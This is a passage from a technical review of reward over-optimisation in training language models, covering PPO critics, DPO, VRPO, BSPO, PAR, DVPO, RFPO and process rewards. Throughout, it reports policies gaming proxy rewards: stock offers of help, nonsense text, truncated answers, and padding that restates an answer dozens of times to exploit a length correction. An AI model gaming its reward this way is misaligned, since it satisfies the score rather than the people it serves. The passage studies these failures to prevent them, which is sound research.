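Best-of-n sampling has no critic and no policy updates, yet its gold score also declines. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. PPO uses far more KL to get the same improvement and the same deterioration. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL. PPO initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

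If PPO's critic caused much of the decline, we would expect PPO to peak lower. The comparison is loose because the two methods differ in many other ways, but it is evidence against a large effect from the critic. It also suggests that KL divergence is a poor measure for detecting such an effect. As Gao and colleagues note, a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. Noise from a bad critic could well cause such changes, which would increase KL divergence without any reward hacking.

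Direct alignment methods go further and also do without a separate reward model. They start from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solve it for the reward, which gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt} ,$$

where β is again the price of KL divergence. Putting this expression into a loss on human comparisons trains the policy directly. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Two others, IPO and SLiC, use different losses.

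In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using all three methods and seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a loose KL constraint, most policies peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and the 1-billion-parameter model declined soonest. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

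Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to a loss that many different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that writes C, which nobody judged, 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. In PPO, the reward model would have to overrate C before the policy moved towards it. The causes of over-optimisation may therefore differ between the two approaches, but it can occur without a critic or a separate reward model.

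### An accurate critic and the speed of hacking

Reward hacking can happen without a critic, but a critic could make it faster. Suppose the reward model adds 0.4 to the score of any response that ends with an offer of further help, even though people don't value the offer. The policy ends 10% of its responses this way. Differences in the rest of the response make the score vary with a standard deviation of 1.

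At the start of the last line, an exact critic's value estimate already reflects the quality of the answer above it. With λ = 1, the offer then gets an advantage of +0.36 and any other ending gets −0.04. If the baseline is instead the prompt's average score, the offer's advantage still averages +0.36, but it also varies with the quality of the answer. The update to the log-odds of the offer has an expected value of 0.036 per response in both cases, but its standard deviation is 0.096 with the exact critic and 0.315 with the prompt average. The expected update therefore equals the standard error after about 7 responses with the critic and 77 with the prompt average.

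The critic would give the same help to a closing line that people do value, if it had the same effect on the score. Less noise speeds up both real improvement and hacking, so an accurate critic may simply bring the policy to the peak of the gold score, and then past it, in fewer steps. Hacks would benefit more only if they were easier to single out, which is possible because a stock phrase, unlike a better argument, uses the same few tokens in every response.

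The evidence for this claim is indirect. Venkatraman and colleagues did raise rewards at λ = 1 by using better-informed value critics, but on tasks with checkable answers, where a higher reward meant a better answer. Most language models' critics are also far from exact, and a critic whose estimates barely vary would provide little of the speed-up in the example.

### Filtering errors in the reward

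In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) claim nearly the opposite, that a stronger critic can protect the policy from a faulty reward. They change PPO's critic in two ways. First, an information bottleneck adds random noise to the critic's internal representation of the text and penalises the amount of information it retains. This is meant to keep only what helps to predict the return. Second, they add a frozen layer that predicts the next token, and extra losses at the tokens where this prediction is most uncertain or most wrong. These losses are meant to make the critic focus on important words.

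At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so this filter could not remove a systematic error in the reward from the expected policy gradient. At a lower λ, it can. Take a fork where path A deserves 0.5 and path B deserves 0.6, but the reward model gives path A 0.9. Suppose the bottleneck prevents the critic from noticing whatever the reward model overrates, so that it predicts 0.5 all along path A. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens still to come, the estimated return for path A is

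$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.95^{100}) + 0.9 \times 0.95^{100} \approx 0.502 ,$$

and the policy correctly prefers path B. With only five tokens to come, the estimate is 0.81, and the policy picks path A. The filter thus works best far from the end of the response. It also depends on luck, because the critic's training targets still contain the inflated score. If the bottleneck discards something that people do value, the policy will stop learning that instead.

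In one test, Zhu and colleagues used a learned reward model and customer-service dialogues. Responses from the model trained with VRPO stayed at 94 to 95 tokens, while those from the PPO and GRPO models became much longer. VRPO raised the dialogue score from 85.87% to 88.13%, but the scores for PPO and GRPO collapsed, with GRPO doing worst. The size of these drops is unclear because the paper's figures, 36.17% for GRPO and 40.13% for PPO, could be either final scores or VRPO's lead over each method. The researchers also applied their changes to the reward model instead of the critic, but they say this corrected the advantages less well.

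In a second test, models trained on mathematics and science questions. The answers used for reward were chosen by majority vote among the models' own samples, so some of them were wrong. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Critic | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 22.37 | 34.64 |
| GRPO | None | 14.41 | 35.19 |
| Dr.GRPO | None | 23.65 | 36.59 |
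| PPO | Ordinary | 20.60 | 34.55 |
| VRPO | Modified | 25.08 | 38.14 |

VRPO scores highest on both models, but Dr.GRPO is only about 1.5 points behind. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It has no critic either, so the lack of one can't be the main reason that GRPO lost eight points on the weaker model.

Zhu and colleagues' ablations are also part of the evidence that the new critic filters noise. The bottleneck alone averaged 38.52% on four mathematics benchmarks, and adding the token losses raised this to 42.41%. Putting the same losses on the policy gave 37.90%, which suggests that applying them to the critic matters. The ablations do not show that the critic's predictions came closer to the true quality of the responses, because the paper evaluates those predictions against targets built from the same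 noisy rewards.

### A deliberately pessimistic critic

A critic can also restrain the policy if its values are deliberately set too low where the reward model is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, BSPO, on this idea. BSPO trains one network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. It treats a token as unsupported if, given the text so far, that token could not occur in that data.

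To check whether the proxy is less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens, they collected responses from throughout RLHF training and compared each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy and gold models ranked the pair the same way 75.91% of the time when the response contained only supported tokens, and 58.10% of the time when it contained any unsupported token. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training, which fits the extremal explanation of the decline.

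BSPO changes the value of each possible next token $y$ after a prefix $s$. Its training target is

$$Q(s,y) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',y')\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is supported,} \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding $y$, and $Q_{\min} = r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is the lowest return possible. Dai and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to a single set of values, and that a policy which follows them ends up using only supported tokens. For such a policy, the values of all supported tokens are the ordinary ones. A KL penalty, in contrast, also discourages the policy from moving to good responses that the reward model can judge perfectly well.

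The separation is less clean during training. If the policy still tends to write an unsupported token after some prefix, the low value spreads back to the supported tokens that led there. In practice, the test for support also needs a cut-off, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. The formula for $Q_{\min}$ has no finite value when γ = 1, the usual choice in RLHF, so developers have to set the floor some other way.

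Dai and colleagues report that BSPO prevented over-optimisation better than the baselines they tried. It works through the critic, which gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support. This is equivalent to ending the response there with the worst possible reward, so BSPO effectively changes the objective. An ordinary critic doesn't penalise unsupported tokens in this way. However, BSPO can't stop hacks that use only supported text. The proxy reward model was wrong about a quarter of the time even on supported responses, and it can learn a preference for long answers from its training data.

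### The reward threshold and an overloaded critic

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, suggest that the critic contributes to hacking. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO against a learned reward model, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The win rate collapsed once the proxy reward passed about 6.0. After one pass through the data, ordinary PPO won only 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. When asked for the contents of a slide presentation, the policy produced text such as "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

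Their remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the proxy reward $r$ with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big) ,$$

where the $r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}$ are the proxy rewards of $M$ responses from the reference model. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's response to that reference response. One reference response worked about as well as ten. The new reward can't exceed 1, and it grows more and more slowly. When the policy's response scores the same as the reference, an extra point of proxy reward adds at a rate of 0.25. With a lead of 6 points, the rate is 0.0025, so the policy has almost no reason to go further.

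With PAR, the policy won 75.37% of the AlpacaEval comparisons after one pass, and its performance held through a second. But PAR did not raise peak performance. At their best checkpoints, ordinary PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.48% and PAR had 69.43%. PAR's main benefit is that it gives developers more time to stop the run. Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the reward also reduced the damage from over-optimisation.

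Fu and colleagues suspect that large rewards make returns vary so much that the critic can't learn to predict them, which leads to unstable advantages and excessive policy updates. They give three pieces of evidence: PAR had a lower and steadier critic loss, a theorem bounds the variance of returns when rewards are bounded, and GRPO, which has no critic, showed no reward hacking in their setting. They did not test the critic's role separately, for example by changing the critic while keeping the reward fixed.

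The loss curves are weak evidence because squared error depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the loss by a factor of 100 without improving the critic, whereas explained variance would stay the same. The theorem's bound, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, is infinite at the γ = 1 they used, although a single final reward between 0 and 1 still has bounded variance.

Some of their other runs count against the hypothesis. One baseline rescaled the rewards to have a running mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which should have spared the critic from large targets. It passed the threshold and collapsed just as badly, with a win rate of 0.12%. A baseline that squeezed rewards into the range from 0 to 1 stayed below the threshold for one pass and did well. The collapse thus followed the proxy reward more closely than the size of the critic's targets. (Running averages also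 make those targets shift during training, so the rescaled run may have troubled the critic in a different way.)

The proxy reward supports the same conclusion, since it kept rising while the win rate fell. If an erratic critic had merely destabilised the policy, we would expect both to fall. The reward model must have given high scores to nonsense, whatever the critic did.

The critic may still have made things worse. Fu and colleagues initialised it from the reward model and set λ to 0.95, the combination that caused trouble in long mathematics responses. Repeating the run with λ = 1 and the same rewards would have tested this more directly.

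### PPO compared with critic-free methods

The studies that train against a learned reward model disagree about which algorithm hacks more.

| Study | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, general chat | Collapsed once the proxy reward passed about 6.0 | No hacking; win rate and proxy reward both dipped slightly late in training |
| Zhu and colleagues, customer-service dialogues | Longer responses, collapse | Longer responses, the worst collapse |
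| Li, Lou and colleagues, general chat | Not tested | Longer responses; one of two chat benchmarks fell for the 4B model |

None of this evidence suggests that dropping the critic reliably prevents reward hacking, or that keeping an ordinary one does. The most favourable result for GRPO is hard to interpret. Besides lacking a critic, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how its updates respond to large rewards. Fu and colleagues also compare training curves rather than policies at equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward.

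Whether two algorithms are compared at equal steps or at equal KL divergence can decide which one looks more resistant to hacking. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose two algorithms follow the same curve, with the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, but $d$ grows nearly three times as fast in one as in the other. When the slower policy reaches $d = 7$, its gold score is 1.48, close to the peak. The faster one is already at $d = 20$, with a score of 0.02. The slower algorithm looks immune to hacking, although its score would decline in the same way with more training.

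A fairer test would be to train the same starting policy with RLOO, PPO with λ = 1 and PPO with λ = 0.95, all against the same frozen reward model, and plot gold score against proxy score for each. If the critic only changes the speed of training, the three curves should nearly coincide. If its bias also worsens over-optimisation, the curve for λ = 0.95 should fall below the other two.

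## What happens when the critic is frozen or used as the reward

The PPO variants above all refit the critic as the policy changes. Two newer methods train a critic once, freeze it, and use it to score the policy's responses for the rest of the run. Decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO) does this with human preferences, and reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO) does it with mathematics problems. Freezing the critic avoids training a second large network alongside the policy. But both methods drop the separate reward, so the policy optimises the critic's predictions, including their errors.

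### Training the value model before the policy

In classic RLHF, the critic learns from no human judgements beyond those used to train the frozen reward model. *Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers could skip the reward model and train a value model directly on the preference data.

DVPO's value model estimates $Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)$, the expected return after the policy writes token $y_t$ in state $s_t$. The extra input τ is a sample of the policy's answers to unrelated questions, meant to tell the network whose return it should predict. The preferred response in each comparison counts as a return of +1 and the rejected one as −1, or else an existing reward model supplies the returns. Training then minimises

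$$\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q_\phi(\tau, s_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) - Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, y_t)\big)^2$$

along the responses in the data, which pulls each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the return.

Huang and colleagues freeze this network during policy training and use its prediction as the advantage, after subtracting the batch's mean prediction and dividing by the standard deviation. They use these advantages in PPO's usual clipped update and don't score the finished response separately. DVPO therefore resembles PPO with λ = 0, where the policy learns only from the critic's predictions, except that DVPO never uses observed returns to correct the critic.

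### The equivalence result and its assumption

Huang and colleagues justify the method with a proof that a frozen value model guides the policy as well as a frozen reward model does. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the reward model's largest error on the offline data, and $\epsilon_Q$ the value model's largest error relative to the true values $Q^\pi$. If no new rewards arrive, the policy gradients from the two models satisfy

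$$\|\nabla_\theta J_R - \nabla_\theta J_Q\| \le \kappa(\epsilon_R, \epsilon_Q),$$

where κ goes to zero as both errors do. The proof first turns the reward model into a value function by solving the Bellman equation,

$$Q_R(s,y) = R(s,y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[Q_R(s',y')\big] ,$$

which sets the value of a token equal to its reward plus the expected value of the next token. This function and the frozen value model are both close to $Q^\pi$, so they are close to each other, and so are their gradients.

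The proof's weak point is its assumption that frozen values stay accurate while the policy changes. This is in doubt because the π in $Q^\pi$ is the policy currently in training, so the value model's target changes with every update. In the earlier arithmetic example, training raised a prefix's value from 0.2 to 0.8. A prediction frozen at 0.2 would then be off by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bound would guarantee very little.

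The two models can push the policy in opposite directions even when both start out exact. For example, a policy might have two ways to open its answer, A and B. Opening B always leads to a response worth 0.6. Opening A leads to a second choice, between a continuation worth 1 and one worth 0, and the policy at first picks each half the time. Opening A is then worth 0.5, so an exact value model rates B higher. As the policy learns to pick the better continuation, the value of A rises towards 1. A critic refitted on fresh scores would rate A higher once the policy picked the better continuation more than 60% of the time. A frozen value model would keep rating B higher, so the policy would end up choosing B and getting only 0.6.

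*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, a later version of the paper (ICLR 2026), calls the two kinds of pretraining "informationally equivalent", which is easier to defend. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so an exact value model's final prediction equals the reward of the complete response, whichever policy wrote it. A developer could use these final predictions as rewards and fit a new critic to them during the run. DVPO instead uses the predictions at every token, and those before the last token depend on the policy.

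### Can a frozen network follow a changing policy?

The input τ could in principle solve this problem. If the sample showed that the policy had become better at arithmetic, the network could raise its prediction without retraining. But the proof merges τ into the state, so it doesn't address how well this works. Huang and colleagues also describe their value model elsewhere as "policy-agnostic", and a model whose predictions ignore the policy can't be right about both the weak policy and the strong one.

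The paper's own example gives some reason for doubt. It lists the model's predictions for two responses to a question that wrongly calls Beijing an island. One begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The predictions should match up to "is", because the text does, yet "is" gets −0.26 in the first response and −0.62 in the second. Normalising over different batches can't explain this, because it would preserve the order of the predictions, and the earlier tokens rank differently in the two responses. Perhaps the two responses came with different samples τ, in which case the choice of sample matters a lot. In the first response, the prediction also drops from 0.21 at "not" to −0.46 at "an", a word that adds almost no information about how the answer will turn out.

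Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, raise a related objection, that DVPO may fail to distinguish policies whose responses begin similarly. Their own frozen value model takes as input a record of which prompts the policy has solved and which it has failed. They tested how well it ranked the prompts a policy would solve above those it wouldn't, using three policies in training. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 to 0.89 during the first pass over the data, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary value model trained alongside the policy. Over all passes the lead shrank, and for one policy it nearly vanished (0.904 against 0.898). So a frozen network can track a policy's progress if it gets the right input. However, $V_0$ makes only one prediction per prompt, before the response begins, so it can't give separate credit to each token.

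### DVPO's results

The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, in that order. Language models act as judges on both.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 10.4 / 8.2 | 13.5 / 11.5 | 13.4 / 10.9 | 15.1 / 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 10.3 / 9.8 | 11.7 / 11.1 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 / 17.1 | 19.4 / 19.6 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 24.7 / 27.4 |
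| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.6 / 34.4 | 36.3 / 35.0 | 34.1 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

DVPO comes first in every row, though only by a little in the second. Its lead over PPO may be partly due to how Huang and colleagues ran PPO. They made four passes over batches of only eight responses, and repeated passes are a known source of instability. DVPO used the same settings but had no critic that could overfit to each batch.

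According to the abstract, DVPO uses 40% less memory and 35% less training time than PPO. The measured savings are 23% and 32% for the 8B model, and 34% and 44% for the 3B model. Compared with GRPO, which also has no critic to train, DVPO used 6% less memory and 17% less time per step on the 8B model.

Huang and colleagues also compared their frozen value model with PPO's critic after training. With Llama 3 8B, the value model picked the preferred response in 68.1% of held-out comparisons, and the critic in 60.6%. They take this as evidence of better value estimates, but the test covers only finished responses, which reward models are already built to compare. The result does suggest that the value model works about as well as an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it scored higher than a reward model trained on the same data for hard chat questions and reasoning,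 but lower for easy chat.

None of these experiments measures over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues report learning curves and final benchmark scores, but they don't plot an independent measure of quality against the value model's score during training. Their closest test compares three KL penalties. Lowering the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced Arena-Hard from 39.2 to 37.5 and AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6 to 41.7, but raised MT-Bench from 7.72 to 8.50. Performance therefore didn't collapse under the looser penalty, at least in runs of this length. The comparison doesn't show how DVPO compares with PPO at the same KL divergence, or what happens after the value model's score stops tracking quality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and they suggest occasionally refreshing the value model with new preference data.

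### Turning a critic into the reward

RFPO was tested much more thoroughly for exploitation. Li, Li and colleagues asked in a September 2026 preprint, *Unlocking the Critic*, whether a critic good enough to serve as a baseline could also replace the verifier.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 worked solutions, then ran 800 steps of ordinary PPO on mathematics problems with a verifier. With γ and λ both 1, the critic learned to estimate the probability of success. They then took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, and froze the critic. The critic had already trained on 563,200 responses marked by the verifier, so the method is label-free only from this point on.

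In the second stage, the critic's output $v$ at the policy's last token becomes the reward, and its outputs at earlier tokens serve as the baseline. A critic's output at the end of a response estimates that response's reward, so freezing the critic and using this output as the reward makes the critic a reward model. Its training labels came from a verifier, whereas in RLHF they come from people.

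Li and colleagues don't normally use the raw output. The reward they recommend is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > 0.5215, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where ℓ is the length of the response and $b(\ell)$ corrects for a length bias in the critic. They estimated $b$ and the threshold once, from 512 responses, on which the rule agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time. The policy then trains with advantages $\hat r - V(s_t)$ and no KL penalty.

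### How well the frozen critic ranks responses

Li and colleagues measured how often the critic scored a correct response above an incorrect one. It did so 96% of the time on responses from the policy near the end of the first stage. Part of that accuracy comes from giving lower scores to responses on hard problems, which doesn't help to choose between two attempts at the same problem. Among attempts at the same problem, the critic was right about 84% of the time, averaged over policies from different stages of training, compared with 58% for always picking the shorter answer. The critic's accuracy drops to 75% if only finished responses are counted.

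They also scored unfinished responses and compared the scores with the eventual outcomes.

| Tokens seen | Ranking across all problems | Ranking within one problem | Share of score variation between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 95.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 90.5% |

For roughly the first thousand tokens, the critic measures little more than the problem's difficulty. As a baseline, it would act much like a group mean over those tokens, which fits the flat predictions other researchers found. Its ranking of responses to the same problem becomes useful only late in the response. At 4,096 tokens, it also reached 0.84 on responses that had not yet given an answer, but only 30 problems still had such responses to compare.

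A critic that ranks responses well may still produce outputs that can't be used as probabilities. Across nine versions of the critic from the same run, the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect responses ranged from 0.46 to 1.08. At step 300, the critic ranked responses better than at step 200, but more than half of its outputs were below 0 or above 1. A developer who freezes a critic therefore has to refit the threshold for that particular critic.

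### Update size and stability

Before choosing these settings, Li and colleagues had logged many failed runs, with and without a verifier. They later grouped the 74 that lasted at least 60 steps by the number of updates per batch. They counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times that value.

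Of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch, 23 failed. Of the 45 runs with a single update per batch, 8 failed, all with 512 or fewer responses per batch. None of the 25 single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch failed, nor did any of the seven single-update runs that used a verifier and a trained critic. Li and colleagues conclude that the instability usually blamed on critics comes from updates that are too large and too noisy.

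The record supports this, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The runs also differed in starting policy, length limit, clipping and reward, and the most stable group includes the runs with the final version of the reward. Starting policy and clipping are less likely to explain the failures with several updates, because those failures came from three different starting policies and included all eight of the several-update runs that used the final clipping range. There is no matching set of critic-free runs, so it is unclear from the record whether a critic makes a policy more sensitive to large updates. The test also measures only entropy, and several runs that passed it ended with badly damaged accuracy.

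### What the policy did with the critic's score

These damaged runs are ablations in which Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward rule one at a time. In the first, the policy received the raw score $v$ as its reward. Within 100 steps, its responses became 73% shorter and its accuracy on held-out competition problems fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. Meanwhile, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate.

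The critic's length bias explains why this paid. Long responses are more often wrong, so some decline in score with length is justified. But on responses from the starting policy of the later runs, the score also fell among correct responses, from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for long ones that still finished, and among incorrect ones from 0.37 to 0.17. Suppose a policy that writes long answers gets 60% of them right, and would get 40% right if it wrote short ones. Its average score is

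$$0.6 \times 0.61 + 0.4 \times 0.17 = 0.43 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.4 \times 0.92 + 0.6 \times 0.37 = 0.59 ,$$

so switching to short answers raises the reward while accuracy drops by a third. Short answers would match the long ones' score even at 12% accuracy.

Li and colleagues then removed the threshold, used $v - b(\ell)$ as a continuous reward, and varied how much of the length correction they applied. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026.

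| Reward | Steps | Change in length | AIME 2026, peak | AIME 2026, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, with a trained critic | 300 | About none | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| Continuous, no correction | 87 | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| Continuous, corrected up to 2,828 tokens | 141 | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Continuous, corrected up to 3,558 tokens | 220 | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Continuous, full correction | 257 | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |
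| Continuous, full correction, group baseline | 161 | +33% | 28.3 | 15.8 |
| Thresholded, mean of three runs | 310–378 | −2% to −7% | 25.7 | 21.2 |

The fully corrected run rose above supervised PPO, which used the verifier, and then fell below its own starting point. Its peak of 29.2 comes from one evaluation on 30 problems in a single run, so it may be partly luck, but it is still the highest after adjusting for picking the best of many noisy evaluations.

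In that run, the policy seems to have exploited the correction more than it exploited the critic. The correction took 0.108 from the score of the shortest responses and added 0.129 to the longest, so a policy could gain up to 0.237 by writing more. That is nearly as much as the average gap between a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, which was 0.256. The policy learned to keep writing until it hit the length limit, and by the end it restated its answer 68 times per response, up from about twice at the start. The problem showed in held-out accuracy, but not in the average raw score, which stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, or in entropy, which hardly changed.

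### The thresholded reward

With the threshold, a response just above the cutoff gets the same reward as one far above it, so raising the score further brings no benefit. The bounded reward in PAR works on a similar principle. The correction still matters, because in a run with a threshold of 0.6 and no correction, responses shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. With both the threshold and the correction, three runs trained for 310 to 378 steps without a collapse, and smoothed response length stayed within 13% of its starting value.

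After 300 steps, one of these runs averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for supervised PPO and 41.3% for a run in which the verifier marked a random half of the responses. Li and colleagues describe this as parity. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so training with the verifier added less than two points, which is too small a gain to separate the methods well.

The thresholded reward also drifted. At the start it passed 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more responses than the verifier did, and by step 300 it passed 4.5 to 5.4 points more. Over the same period, the true success rate on training problems rose by only one or two points, compared with 3.6 for supervised PPO, so most of the increase in reward did not come from more correct responses. This looks like the early part of an over-optimisation curve, before the gold reward starts to fall. The critic's ranking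 of responses showed no significant decline in these runs, so the drift came mainly from an outdated threshold. When the verifier marked half of the responses, the final gap between the reward's pass rate and the verifier's was only 1.3 points.

A critic also can't accurately score text unlike anything it was trained on. When Li and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% finished, and only 21% of those the critic scored above the threshold were correct. Training a policy on the raw score with this limit raised its success rate on training problems from 5.5% to 19.3%, but lowered its held-out accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses finished, and RFPO with a refitted correction did slightly better than supervised PPO under the same limit (47.6% against 46.6%).

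Freezing the critic cut the time per step by 28%, which saves 107 GPU-hours in a 300-step run. Training the critic had taken 939 GPU-hours, including validation. If all of that time is counted as part of RFPO, it would take nine runs to save as much, but the same training also produced the starting policy.

### A frozen baseline and a frozen reward

RFPO uses the same network as both the reward and the baseline, but only its use as the reward can explain the exploitation. At λ = 1, a baseline doesn't change the expected update, however wrong it is. If the critic underrates long responses, using it as a baseline makes the update noisier, while using it as the reward rewards the policy for writing short ones. In ordinary PPO, clipping can let the baseline's errors change the expected update, but clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

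The ablations support this, since changing the reward prevented the collapse but changing the baseline did not. The runs with a thresholded reward used the same frozen baseline as most of the continuous-reward runs and didn't collapse. Another run kept the continuous reward but replaced the critic's baseline with group-relative advantages, and it rose and fell much as the other continuous-reward runs did, peaking at 28.3 and ending at 15.8.

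Li and colleagues never tested the frozen critic as a baseline with the verifier's reward on every response. The closest run, which used half of the labels, stayed stable. In their formula, the baseline for a token also seems to include the token itself. Taken literally, this means the baseline could depend on the choice of token, which it is supposed to be independent of, but it is probably loose notation.

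Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, do keep the verifier and freeze only the baseline. Their method samples a few responses, with rewards of 1 or −1, and blends their mean $\bar v$ with the prediction $V$ of the frozen model $V_0$:

$$b = w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\big(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - 1/k\big) ,$$

where $k$ is the number of responses. Suppose one response in four is correct, so that the mean is −0.5. If the model predicted 0, chance could easily explain the gap, and the baseline stays at 0. If it predicted 0.5, the mean gets a weight of 0.75 and the baseline becomes −0.25. When the two disagree, the method can also sample more responses. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, though the extra sampling may account for some of it. The blend isn't a pure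 baseline, since the mean and the weight both depend on the response's own score. But a wrong prediction from the frozen model can't turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one.

A frozen baseline is safe in this sense only at λ = 1. In the earlier fork example with λ = 0.95, refitting eventually corrected a critic that overrated the worse path. With a frozen critic, the error would stay and the policy would settle on that path. Even at λ = 1, a frozen baseline gets noisier as the policy moves away from the one it was fitted to. RFPO hardly tested this, because the policy's success rate barely changed during the second stage.

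The evidence from RFPO is also narrow, because it comes from one model family with 4 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics, and most of the ablations are single runs. The raw-score run, which has the most dramatic numbers, used an earlier policy and critic and a longer response limit than the others. With the final policy and critic, the continuous run with no correction failed in the same way but more mildly, with responses 35% shorter after 87 steps. Li and colleagues also started from an exact verifier, so every error in the reward came from the critic that replaced it. In RLHF the reward model already has errors, and a frozen value model like DVPO's would replace one imperfect scorer with another. Training a policy against each and scoring both runs with the same gold model could show which one the policy exploits sooner.

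## Step-by-step scores used as rewards

RFPO took its reward from the critic's output at the last token. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually a line or short paragraph, so the policy can receive a reward at every step instead of only at the end.

The training labels come from people or from a program. People judged each step of the solutions in PRM800K, a public mathematics dataset. A program can instead label each step with a Monte Carlo estimate, which it makes by having a language model continue the solution from that step. According to Yang and colleagues, these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

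A model trained on automatic labels estimates the chance of success from a prefix, much as a critic does. Using this estimate only as a baseline doesn't change the expected update, but adding it to the reward makes it part of what the policy maximises.

### Sums and differences

Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.4, and three steps of a solution raise the chance of success to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the value after each step counts as a reward, the response earns 1.8. Even if every value is exactly right, the policy can earn more by adding three empty steps, such as "Let us continue." The chance of success stays at 0.7, so each empty step earns another 0.7 and the total rises to 3.9.

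If the reward is instead the change in value, each of the three real steps gets 0.1 and the empty steps get 0. The total is 0.3 with or without the empty steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. The best policy stays the same, however badly Φ measures progress. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero once the response has ended, the additions telescope:

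$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0) .$$

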